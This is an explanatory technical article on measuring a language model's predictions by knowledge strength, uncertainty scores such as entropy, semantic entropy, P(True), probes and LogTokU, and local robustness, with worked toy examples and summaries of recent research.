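# Knowledge strength, uncertainty and local robustness: three ways to measure a language model's prediction

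## What a prediction is, and three questions to ask about it

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model writes by repeating this step. People tend to consult a model when they have no answer key, so they can't check whether its prediction is correct. Researchers have therefore looked for other properties of a prediction to measure. Some metrics estimate how much knowledge the model has about a question, or how uncertain its answer is. Others estimate how large a change to the model or its prompt it would take to change the answer.

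### From hidden state to token

The model converts the text into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The last list before any token gets a score is the hidden state, h. Every token i in the vocabulary also has a fixed list of the same length, its output embedding w_i. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, z_i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

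p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers (real ones have thousands) and a vocabulary of three tokens. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" produces h = (2, 1).

| Token | Output embedding | Logit | Probability |
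|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 | 0.705 |
| Sydney | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 0.260 |
| Melbourne | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 0.035 |

The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 77.4, so Canberra's probability is 54.6 / 77.4, or about 0.705. The logit margin, the difference between the logits of the top token and the runner-up, is 1.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28, 0.88 and 0.12. They argue that the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, reflects how much relevant material the model was trained on.

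The program then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the toy model answers "Canberra" every time. Sampled decoding draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the toy model answers "Sydney" about one time in four. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until it reaches a stopping rule. With sampling, two runs on the same input may give different answers. To show that a disturbance changed an answer, a robustness experiment therefore needs greedy decoding or enough samples to average out the randomness.

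### Three questions

Does the model have the knowledge required for the answer? How uncertain is it about the answer? How large a disturbance would change the answer?

"Knowledge" and "unsure" are shorthand here. A model knows something when its weights, the numbers set during training, encode the information. It is unsure when its probabilities, or its answers to the same question asked repeatedly, are spread over several alternatives.

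*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes the Token Constraint Bound, an estimate of how far the hidden state can move before the next-token prediction changes significantly. It describes the bound as complementary to uncertainty metrics focused on "knowledge strength", a phrase it attributes to Ma and colleagues, who write of "evidence strength". Elsewhere, it applies "knowledge strength" loosely to scores such as entropy, which measures how spread out the output probabilities are. The paper therefore contrasts robustness with knowledge and uncertainty together. It is better to keep all three separate, because even in ordinary cases one does not determine the others.

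Someone who has believed since school that Sydney is the capital of Australia lacks the fact, feels no doubt, and will give the same answer however the question is phrased. Language models make errors that are just as firm, and ignorance is not always the cause. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a word problem about Felix, who earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and has earned $60 from 12 trees. The model had to find the average number of branches he trimmed per tree, which is 20. With suitable worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 100%. When they added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, accuracy fell to 0%, while the logit margin rose from 3.25 to 5.23 and the Token Constraint Bound rose from 8.20 to 46.97. The model could solve the problem, but its wrong answer was firmer than its right one. This single example shows that such a state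 exists, but not how common it is. Some of the firmness may also come from the reasoning the model had already written, since the experimenters typically measured just before the first token of the final number.

There is broader evidence that a model's certainty does not always match its knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined questions for which Llama and Gemma models had the correct knowledge. The models still gave a significant share of their wrong answers with high certainty, and many of their correct answers with lower certainty. *HACK* (2025) classifies errors along two separate axes, knowledge and certainty, and calls an error "certainty misalignment" when a model makes it with high certainty despite having the knowledge.

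The opposite case is a lucky guess, where the model answers correctly without knowing the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the question "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" A model that has no idea but names a date anyway will be right about once in 365 tries. Even then, it might well give a different date if the question were reworded.

Some questions have several right answers. When Ma and colleagues asked a LLaMA-2 model to name a president, the most probable first word of a name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377. When they asked about the future of the universe, the model's answer had a very high probability. They attribute the difference to the model having learned the names of many presidents but only one hypothesis about the universe. Two examples cannot establish that, but they show why a low probability is poor evidence of ignorance. The president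 question also shows that fragility can be harmless, because a small push might replace "Barack" with "George" and the answer would still be right.

The properties can still be related. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, then added the option "none of the above". In every model, the predictions that changed had been more uncertain beforehand, on average, than those that stayed the same. But because this is an average, many individual predictions could still be both certain and fragile.

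Correctness is a fourth property, and none of the other three guarantees it. The model got the Felix problem wrong even though it had the ability to solve it, its output was nearly certain, and its prediction was hard to change.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model learns, because the outcome is random or several answers are acceptable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no further training will improve on a 50% forecast for heads. For epistemic uncertainty, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained mainly on English that is given text in a language with little written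 material. Training on more text in that language would reduce the uncertainty. The president question is mostly aleatoric, and the birthday question is epistemic.

The distinction is useful, but researchers measure epistemic uncertainty in ways that can give opposite results. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty, considers a learner that has ruled out every possible model of the data except two, which assign probability 1 to contradictory predictions. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if one measures it by how much the remaining models' predictions differ, but close to zero if one measures it by how many models remain. A third school measures how far the question lies from well-established training data, which may give yet another result. So readers need to see the formula to interpret a number labelled "epistemic uncertainty".

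Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is also hard in practice. Repeated sampling does not separate them because both make sampled answers vary, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the difficulty by assuming that its curated test questions contain negligible ambiguity, though it acknowledges that some probably remains. This assumption is reasonable for a benchmark of trivia questions but much less so for the requests people type.

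### Grading an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score is any number meant to be high when an answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers judge these scores in two main ways, each using different criteria.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c. A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help find its errors. For example, a model that gets 70% of a test right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on that test, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

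AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score picks out the errors. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in five (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and so does the constant confidence of 0.7. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

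Ma and colleagues tested entropy as an uncertainty score for six Llama models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human falsehoods. The AUROC depended on the method used to grade the answers as well as on the uncertainty score. It was between 64% and 73% with a text-similarity measure as the grader, and between 55% and 65% with a language model.

How well a score works also depends on what it has to predict. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses AUROC to measure how well certainty on a normal prompt predicts which correct answers a model will keep when the prompt is misleading. For one model and one type of attack, entropy reached 0.732, and the probability of the correct answer reached 0.958. The second result is impressive, but computing that probability requires knowing the correct answer.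 In some of the other models, high certainty on the normal prompt did not guarantee resistance to the misleading one.

### Local robustness

The standard definition comes from work on neural networks that sort inputs into classes. In the version of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), a model F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

In words, the prediction is the same everywhere inside a ball of radius ε around the input. Applying this to a language model requires three choices.

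A robustness test might disturb the wording of the question, the surrounding context, the network's internal computation or the final hidden state. Results for one do not necessarily apply to another. A prediction may stay the same under large movements of the hidden state but still change when someone rewords the question, if the rewording moves the hidden state even further.

Experimenters usually measure the size of a disturbance to a hidden state by the Euclidean length of the change. Changes to text have no natural measure of size, so experimenters define their own. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades its disturbances by severity, up to level five, and records the first level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's baseline. How comparable such levels are depends on how the experimenters designed them.

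The effect of a change to the hidden state depends on its direction as well as its size. Moving the toy model's hidden state from (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.6) changes the logits to 2.8 for Canberra, 3.0 for Sydney and 1.6 for Melbourne, so the answer flips to Sydney. Moving it equally far in another direction, from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.6), leaves Canberra's margin over Sydney at exactly 1. *When to Trust AI* (2023) defines the maximal safe radius as the distance from an input to the nearest point where the classification changes. That point may lie in any direction. One successful attack therefore shows that the radius is no larger than the change it made, but even a hundred failed attacks don't guarantee a larger radius, because they may have pushed in the wrong directions.

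In the strictest sense, an answer changes only when a different token becomes the most probable, which is called a flip. Liu and colleagues instead set a tolerance for how far the whole probability distribution may shift. If the toy hidden state moves to (1.6, 1.4), Canberra remains the most probable token, but its probability falls from 0.705 to 0.504. The answer hasn't flipped, but the shift would exceed a tight tolerance and so count as a change.

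Others also require the prediction to be correct. *When to Trust AI* defines local robustness relative to the true label, and *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists one criterion that requires the same prediction throughout the ball and another that requires the same correct label. A wrong prediction can be extremely robust if it only has to stay the same, but it has no robustness if it must also be correct, because it fails even on the undisturbed input. Detecting errors that persist when the input is disturbed therefore requires the definition that doesn't use the true label.

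### One prediction or a whole dataset

Local robustness is a property of a single prediction, but most published figures on the sensitivity of language models are averages over a dataset. For instance, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy ranged from 54% to 93% depending on the order of the examples in the prompt. Many answers must have changed to produce that range, but we can't tell from it which ones are fragile.

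Average accuracy can also stay the same when many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If rewording the questions makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy is still 70%, although a fifth of the answers changed.

No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie close to a boundary between two classes, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) explains. The paper therefore requires stability only where the top class leads by at least a set margin. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues instead for a probabilistic requirement, which considers only pairs of neighbouring inputs that are likely to occur in the real world. That may well be the better property for deciding whether to deploy a system, but it is not enough to decide whether to trust a particular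 answer.

### Two words to watch

Authors use "confident" and "robust" in conflicting senses. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that definitions of confidence and uncertainty vary between papers and that some papers use the terms interchangeably. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* defines "confidence" as the score of a class minus the highest score of any other class, which for the top class is the logit margin.

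The meaning of "robust" varies even more. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, found the notion "ill-defined" and found that papers use related concepts differently. The "stability" score in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* increases when a model stays correct under strong disturbance, so repeating the same wrong answer does not raise it. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), robustness means that the confidence score stays the same when someone alters the prompt in irrelevant ways. The metric compares scores only across prompts that produced equivalent answers, so a changed answer does not lower the measured robustness.

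## Uncertainty read from probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

Uncertainty scores differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some use the probabilities that the model already computes. Others compare several of the model's answers to the same question, or use the confidence it states when asked how sure it is. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's hidden states.

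### Token probabilities

The simplest score is one minus the probability of the top token. For the toy model's answer, "Canberra", it is 1 − 0.705 = 0.295. The score is the same whether the top token has one strong rival or a thousand weak ones. Token entropy uses the whole distribution:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_V ln p_V)

For the toy model, the three terms are 0.246, 0.350 and 0.118, so the entropy is about 0.71 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The entropy would be zero if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three tokens were equally likely.

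Most answers are longer than one token. Sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a likelihood of 0.36. The product shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a likelihood of 0.35, although each is at least as probable as any token in the three-token answer. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities. Perplexity, the exponential of the negative of that average, is 1.41 for the short answer and 1.11 for the long one, and a lower value means more certainty.

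These scores require access to the model's probabilities but need almost no extra computation once the model has written its answer. Their main weakness is that the probability may be split between two ways of saying the same thing. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, points out that sequence likelihood does not separate variation in wording from uncertainty about meaning. The scores also leave out whatever evidence Ma and colleagues find in the overall size of the logits.

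### Repeated answers

Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one. If six of ten samples give the same answer, self-consistency is 0.6. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes the rationale that an uncertain model will produce different answers on different samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness. Counting agreement is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning.

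Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) follows a 2024 version of the procedure. It samples five answers to each question and puts two answers in the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose ten samples answer the question about Australia's capital, and six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. Then

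SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

Suppose the six Canberra answers come in three wordings, each used twice, while the Sydney answers are identical. A program that compares exact strings counts five different answers, with shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.56 nats. The extra 0.66 nats come entirely from differences in wording, not from greater uncertainty about the capital.

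Semantic entropy requires generating several complete answers and comparing them in pairs (up to 45 pairs for ten answers). The counting version above uses only the text of the answers. Other versions weight each answer by its likelihood, so they also need the model's probabilities. Some related methods also reword the question between samples.

### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a self-evaluation score called P(True) in 2022. The experimenter shows the model a question with the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the logits of the two replies:

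P(True) = exp(z_True) / (exp(z_True) + exp(z_False))

Logits of 2 for "True" and 0.5 for "False" give "True" a probability of 0.82 when only those two answers are compared. Verbalised confidence is even simpler, because the model writes down how certain it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to do this in 2022, and later researchers got models to do it by prompting alone. Verbalised confidence is one of the few scores available to someone who can see only a model's text.

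How well self-evaluation works depends heavily on the model. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods and found that verbalised confidence performed about 16% better on the Qwen3 models than on the Llama 3.2 models, and P(True) about 12% better. Both families also did better at larger sizes, though the largest of these four models had only 4 billion parameters.

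### Probes

To build a probe, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, record a hidden state for each question and label it according to whether the model answered correctly. They then fit a list of weights u and a constant b so that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u·h + b)))

matches the labels as closely as possible. If the toy model had a probe with u = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, its hidden state (2, 1) would give u·h + b = 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The hidden state may come from any layer of the network. It may also come from any position in the text: SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, uses the end of the answer, while P(IK), short for "I know", uses the end of the question.

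| Score | What it needs | Cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability, token entropy, sequence likelihood | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Self-consistency | Several sampled answers | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers and a way to compare meanings | Several more answers and the comparisons |
| P(True) | Logits | One more short call to the model |
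| Verbalised confidence | Text only | A few more words, or one short call |
| Probe | Hidden states and labelled questions | Training once, then almost none |

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* timed several scores for Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Perplexity took 9.8 seconds per problem, P(True) 22.3 and semantic entropy 151.8. The model presumably spent most of the 9.8 seconds writing the answer, which a user would need anyway. Semantic entropy took the longest but had the lowest AUROC of the three in this test, at 60% compared with about 65% for the other two.

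### How well the scores find errors

*Calibration Is Not Enough* compared ten scores on 11 models, whose known sizes range from 7 to 123 billion parameters. These are average AUROCs for five of the scores on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works:

| Score | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 68% | 84% |
| P(True) | 73% | 80% |
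| Verbalised confidence | 64% | 66% |
| Probe at the end of the answer (SAPLMA) | 75% | 88% |
| Probe at the end of the question (P(IK)) | 68% | 82% |

The answer probe ranks first on both datasets, but it had the advantage of training on labelled questions. The AUROC of sequence likelihood differed by 16 points between the datasets, more than the gap between the best and worst scores on SciQ. An AUROC from a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a score works.

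In the same experiment, sequence likelihood ranked errors well on PopQA but was poorly calibrated. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 39 percentage points. Verbalised confidence had a calibration error of 61 points.

That comparison left out scores based on repeated sampling, which Ou and colleagues included. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA trivia questions, AUROC was 71% for perplexity, 70% for semantic entropy, 65% for P(True) and 58% for verbalised confidence. In this test, repeated sampling again did no better than a single pass. Across four small models and seven performance measures, however, the two best methods sample several answers and measure how similar they are to one another.

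On GSM8K, most of the scores for Qwen3-1.7B did worse than guessing, with 39% for perplexity and 46% for semantic entropy. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning and seems to have got almost every problem wrong. With so few right answers to compare against, the estimates have margins of error of around five points, and we can learn little from them about how the scores behave when a model can do the task.

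Althoubi tested eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on five mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each question. Entropy over the eight final answers gave an average AUROC between 83% and 88%. Entropy over the tokens of the answer was far less reliable, with an AUROC that ranged from 39% to 80% across benchmarks within a single model.

Reasoning may explain part of this. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, using the same weights. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was correct. A higher probability for the answer's tokens raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. He suggests that the reasoning commits the model to an answer before the model writes it, so the probability measures the strength of that commitment. The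 reversal did not occur in the 32-billion-parameter version, but the signal's weight in the formula was much smaller with reasoning off.

One of his checks, on length, matters for interpreting any such result. Output length alone gave an AUROC of between 76% and 97% on open-ended mathematics, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. Counting expressions of doubt such as "maybe" and "wait" gave 81% for Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 benchmark, but only 47% after he removed the effect of length. A new score must therefore have a higher AUROC than length alone before it can count as evidence of anything subtler.

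The other check concerns luck. On a multiple-choice test, no score computed from the model's output can separate a lucky guess from a wrong one. Suppose a model has accuracy a, a random guess succeeds with probability c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. The share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew. A perfect score ranks these above every error, but it ranks the rest, which were guesses, above an error only half the time. Gemma-3-12B was 38.6% accurate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, so it knew about 18% of the answers and guessed 53% of the ones it got right. The ceiling is therefore 73.5%, and the 60.5% that Althoubi measured for agreement is not as poor as it looks.

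### Errors that repeat

If all ten samples give the same answer, the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 and self-consistency is 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls wrong answers of this kind self-consistent errors. According to Althoubi's summary of its results, which used 15 samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 88% on other errors but only 46% on self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 50% because some correct answers vary a little between samples, which gives them a higher entropy than an error that never varies.

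*Too Consistent to Detect* found that self-consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. All four of the detection methods it tested had clear trouble detecting these errors, including methods that do not rely on consistency. The paper's proposed probe, which also uses a second model, improved detection.

Reasoning appears to make errors more repetitive. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of four wrong answers are 12 and the fourth is 15, three of the six pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average was 0.38 with reasoning off and 0.51 with reasoning on. The average rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. Each comparison used the same weights with reasoning on and off, so differences in training can't explain the rise.

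Reasoning made agreement among samples only slightly worse at detecting errors. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 92% with reasoning on and 95% with it off. Reasoning also left fewer errors. Althoubi tested weighting the votes by confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset significantly improved on a plain majority vote.

Popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, can easily lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy on this benchmark averaged 0.060 nats for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of only 58%. Probes on hidden states reached between 77% and 92%. This suggests that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the sampled answers lack, although the probes also learned from labelled examples, which semantic entropy does not use.

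In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separated errors by whether the model expressed doubt. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions and used "confabulation" only for answers that were wrong and expressed no doubt under every prompt and sampling setting they tried. When one of the prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of confabulations, against 31% of the cases where the model had expressed doubt that a reader could see.

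Detectors varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Confabulations also made up only 4% of errors in this setting, because the invitation turned most of them into admissions of doubt. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used internal states were best at detecting confabulations and those that relied on stated doubt were worst.

### Before the model answers

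Some scores can be computed before the model answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded hidden states after models had processed a question but before they generated a token. A linear probe trained on trivia predicted whether the answer would be correct, and it also worked on other sets of factual questions. The probe outperformed the models' stated predictions across three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe had usually given it a low chance of success.

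The approach also works for programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 88%. Prompt length alone gave 66%, so the hidden state contains considerably more information than the length of the prompt.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found that a model has several internal gauges of certainty. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer of nine models on each of 16 datasets. Most probes predicted whether the model's answer was correct better than chance, even in models that had only been pretrained. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy was 76% on TriviaQA and 58% on GSM8K, compared with 50% for chance. These figures are somewhat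 inflated because they come from the best layer for each dataset.

A probe trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on another, and the weight vectors of different probes were nearly at right angles. The failure to transfer is stronger evidence of separate signals, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Probes did transfer among the three sets of maths problems and among factual datasets, which fits the success of the trivia probe in *No Answer Needed*. The signals were clearest in the layers between the middle of the network and three quarters of the way up. Training models to follow instructions made the signals clearer, while increasing model size had little effect.

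*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* measures uncertainty without training a probe. It asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately and computes P(Yes), the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Its full method, Internal Confidence, computes this probability at many layers and token positions and averages the results, giving the most weight to the last layer and last token. For Qwen2.5-14B, Internal Confidence had an average AUROC of 67% over three datasets, compared with 61% for P(Yes) from the last position alone. For the smaller Phi-3 model, averaging did not improve AUROC.

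Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per problem in the GSM8K timing test and had an AUROC of 67%, slightly higher than perplexity or P(True). The entropy of the question's tokens did about as well on GSM8K, at 66%. At least for mathematics, then, much of the information a score gets from the question may be how difficult or unusual it is.

A confidence score can perform well using only the difficulty of each question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulated 100,000 questions whose difficulty, defined as the chance of a wrong answer, was spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score based only on difficulty was perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 83%, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. Such a score can help decide when to look up a fact or pass a question to a larger model, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

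## Logits as evidence of how much the model knows

A low token probability can mean that a model has no good answer or that it has several. Ma and colleagues proposed LogTokU ("logits-induced token uncertainty") in 2025 to tell these cases apart. It uses logits instead of probabilities and needs only the answer the model has already written. It is the method Liu and colleagues cite when they contrast robustness with "knowledge strength".

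### Why knowing more can lower a probability

A language model learns by comparing its prediction with the next token of a training text. If the text answers a question with "Barack", training raises the probability of "Barack" and lowers that of every other token, including "George". A text that answers the same question with "George" has the opposite effect. If both answers appear equally often, neither can end up with much more than half the probability, and each additional president who appears as an answer leaves less for these two.

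Ma and colleagues imagine two questions. One appears three times in a model's training data, with answers a, b and c. The other appears 3,000 times, with answers that fall into the same three groups. The probabilities could be identical for both questions, but Ma and colleagues argue that the logits would differ, because a suitable token's logit grows as the model trains on more examples that support that token.

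LogTokU therefore gives each token two uncertainty scores. Epistemic uncertainty is high when the leading logits are low overall, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when several tokens have similar logits. The examples below come from a LLaMA-2 chat model's answer about diabetes.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Intended meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model lacks knowledge and has no clear candidate | It recommends the metal chromium to patients |
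| High | Low | The model lacks knowledge, but one token stands out | It repeats "Glucomannan", which it had already named |
| Low | Low | The model knows which token comes next | It completes the fixed phrase "has been" |
| Low | High | The model knows several suitable tokens | It writes a comma where many words would do |

Probabilities alone cannot separate the first row from the last, or the second from the third.

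### From logits to two uncertainties

The formulas come from evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018. The idea is similar to learning the mix of colours in a bag by drawing balls from it. If three draws give three different colours, many mixes are still plausible, but if 3,000 draws split evenly among those colours, the mix is almost certainly close to a third of each. A Dirichlet distribution gives the plausibility of each possible mix, and its parameters, written α, act roughly like counts of the balls drawn in each colour.

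LogTokU takes the K largest logits at a position and treats them as the counts:

α_k = z_k, and α_0 = α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K

Epistemic uncertainty is the number of candidates divided by the evidence for them, with one added to each count:

EU = K / ((α_1 + 1) + (α_2 + 1) + … + (α_K + 1))

Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected entropy, meaning the average entropy of all the possible mixes, weighted by their plausibility:

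AU = −Σ (α_k / α_0) × (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1))

The sum runs over the K tokens, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When α_k and α_0 are whole numbers, ψ(α_0 + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1) simplifies to 1/(α_k + 1) + 1/(α_k + 2) + … + 1/α_0.

The logit pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28) give the same probabilities. With K = 2, the epistemic uncertainty is 2 / (21 + 19) = 0.050 for the first pair and 2 / (31 + 29) = 0.033 for the second.

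| Logits | Probabilities | Ordinary entropy | EU | AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 0.679 |
| 30 and 28 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.033 | 0.684 |

Epistemic uncertainty falls by a third although the probabilities are the same, as intended. The aleatoric uncertainty in the last column is more surprising. It is close to 0.693, the entropy of two equally likely tokens, even though the model gives the top token 88%. This happens because softmax uses the exponentials of the logits, while the Dirichlet formula uses the logits themselves, which gives the top token an expected share of only 20/38, or 53%. LogTokU's aleatoric uncertainty therefore doesn't measure the uncertainty of the model's own next-token distribution.

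To score a token, Ma and colleagues multiply the two uncertainties and take the reciprocal:

R = 1 / (AU × EU)

This gives 29.5 for the first pair and 43.9 for the second. An answer's score is the average over its least reliable tokens, so that many routine words don't outweigh a few doubtful ones.

Because the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are multiplied, a token with an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.2 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.6 gets the same score as one with the values swapped. The score therefore does not separate cases that the table above was meant to distinguish. Ma and colleagues accept that a token with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty will count as reliable, although they say it carries some risk. A model that has learned one wrong idea about an unfamiliar subject would probably produce this combination.

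### What the experiments found

The main test compared LogTokU with token probability, entropy and four methods that sample ten answers, including two versions of semantic entropy. It used six Llama models on TruthfulQA, with either text similarity or a language model as the grader. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Model | Entropy, text similarity | LogTokU, text similarity | Entropy, model as judge | LogTokU, model as judge |
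|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 64.3 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 69.1 | 71.8 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 68.6 | 71.0 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 73.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 55.3 | 61.0 |

LogTokU beats entropy in every row. Its average lead is 5.5 points when grading uses text similarity and 2.8 points when it uses a language model. With language-model grading, one version of semantic entropy matches LogTokU on LLaMA-2 70B.

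The lead also depends on how many tokens go into the score. For LLaMA-2 13B, the 79.8% comes from averaging the 25 least reliable tokens, the best setting that Ma and colleagues tried. When they averaged all the tokens, LogTokU scored 69.1% and entropy 68.8%. Answer length may partly explain why the 25-token setting does better, because a long answer has more tokens from which to draw the worst 25 and so tends to look less reliable even if its tokens are no worse. A comparison with answer length alone, as Althoubi did for other scores, would show how much length matters.

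The other experiment used SemEval, a set of tweets that may each express several of 11 emotions. The model named one emotion, then added a second only if its epistemic uncertainty was low. It gained a point if the second label was correct and could lose points if it was wrong. LogTokU had the best score for all six models, with 86.2% on LLaMA-2 13B compared with 74.9% for entropy. The margin was only 1.6 percentage points on Llama 3 3B.

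These baselines were not strong. The probability rule added a second label when the first had a high probability, which leaves little probability for any other label. The paper also describes the entropy rule in two opposite ways, once as adding the second label when entropy is high and once as adding it when entropy is low.

### What softmax discards

Softmax discards only one number per position, though the two pairs of logits make the loss look larger. The following objection is based on reasoning from the formulas, not on a published experiment.

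Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln p_i = z_i − ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V))

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

ln p_i − ln p_j = z_i − z_j

The full list of probabilities therefore preserves every difference between logits but loses any common shift, a single number added to all of them. For example, the logit pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28) differ by a common shift of 10, so they give the same probabilities.

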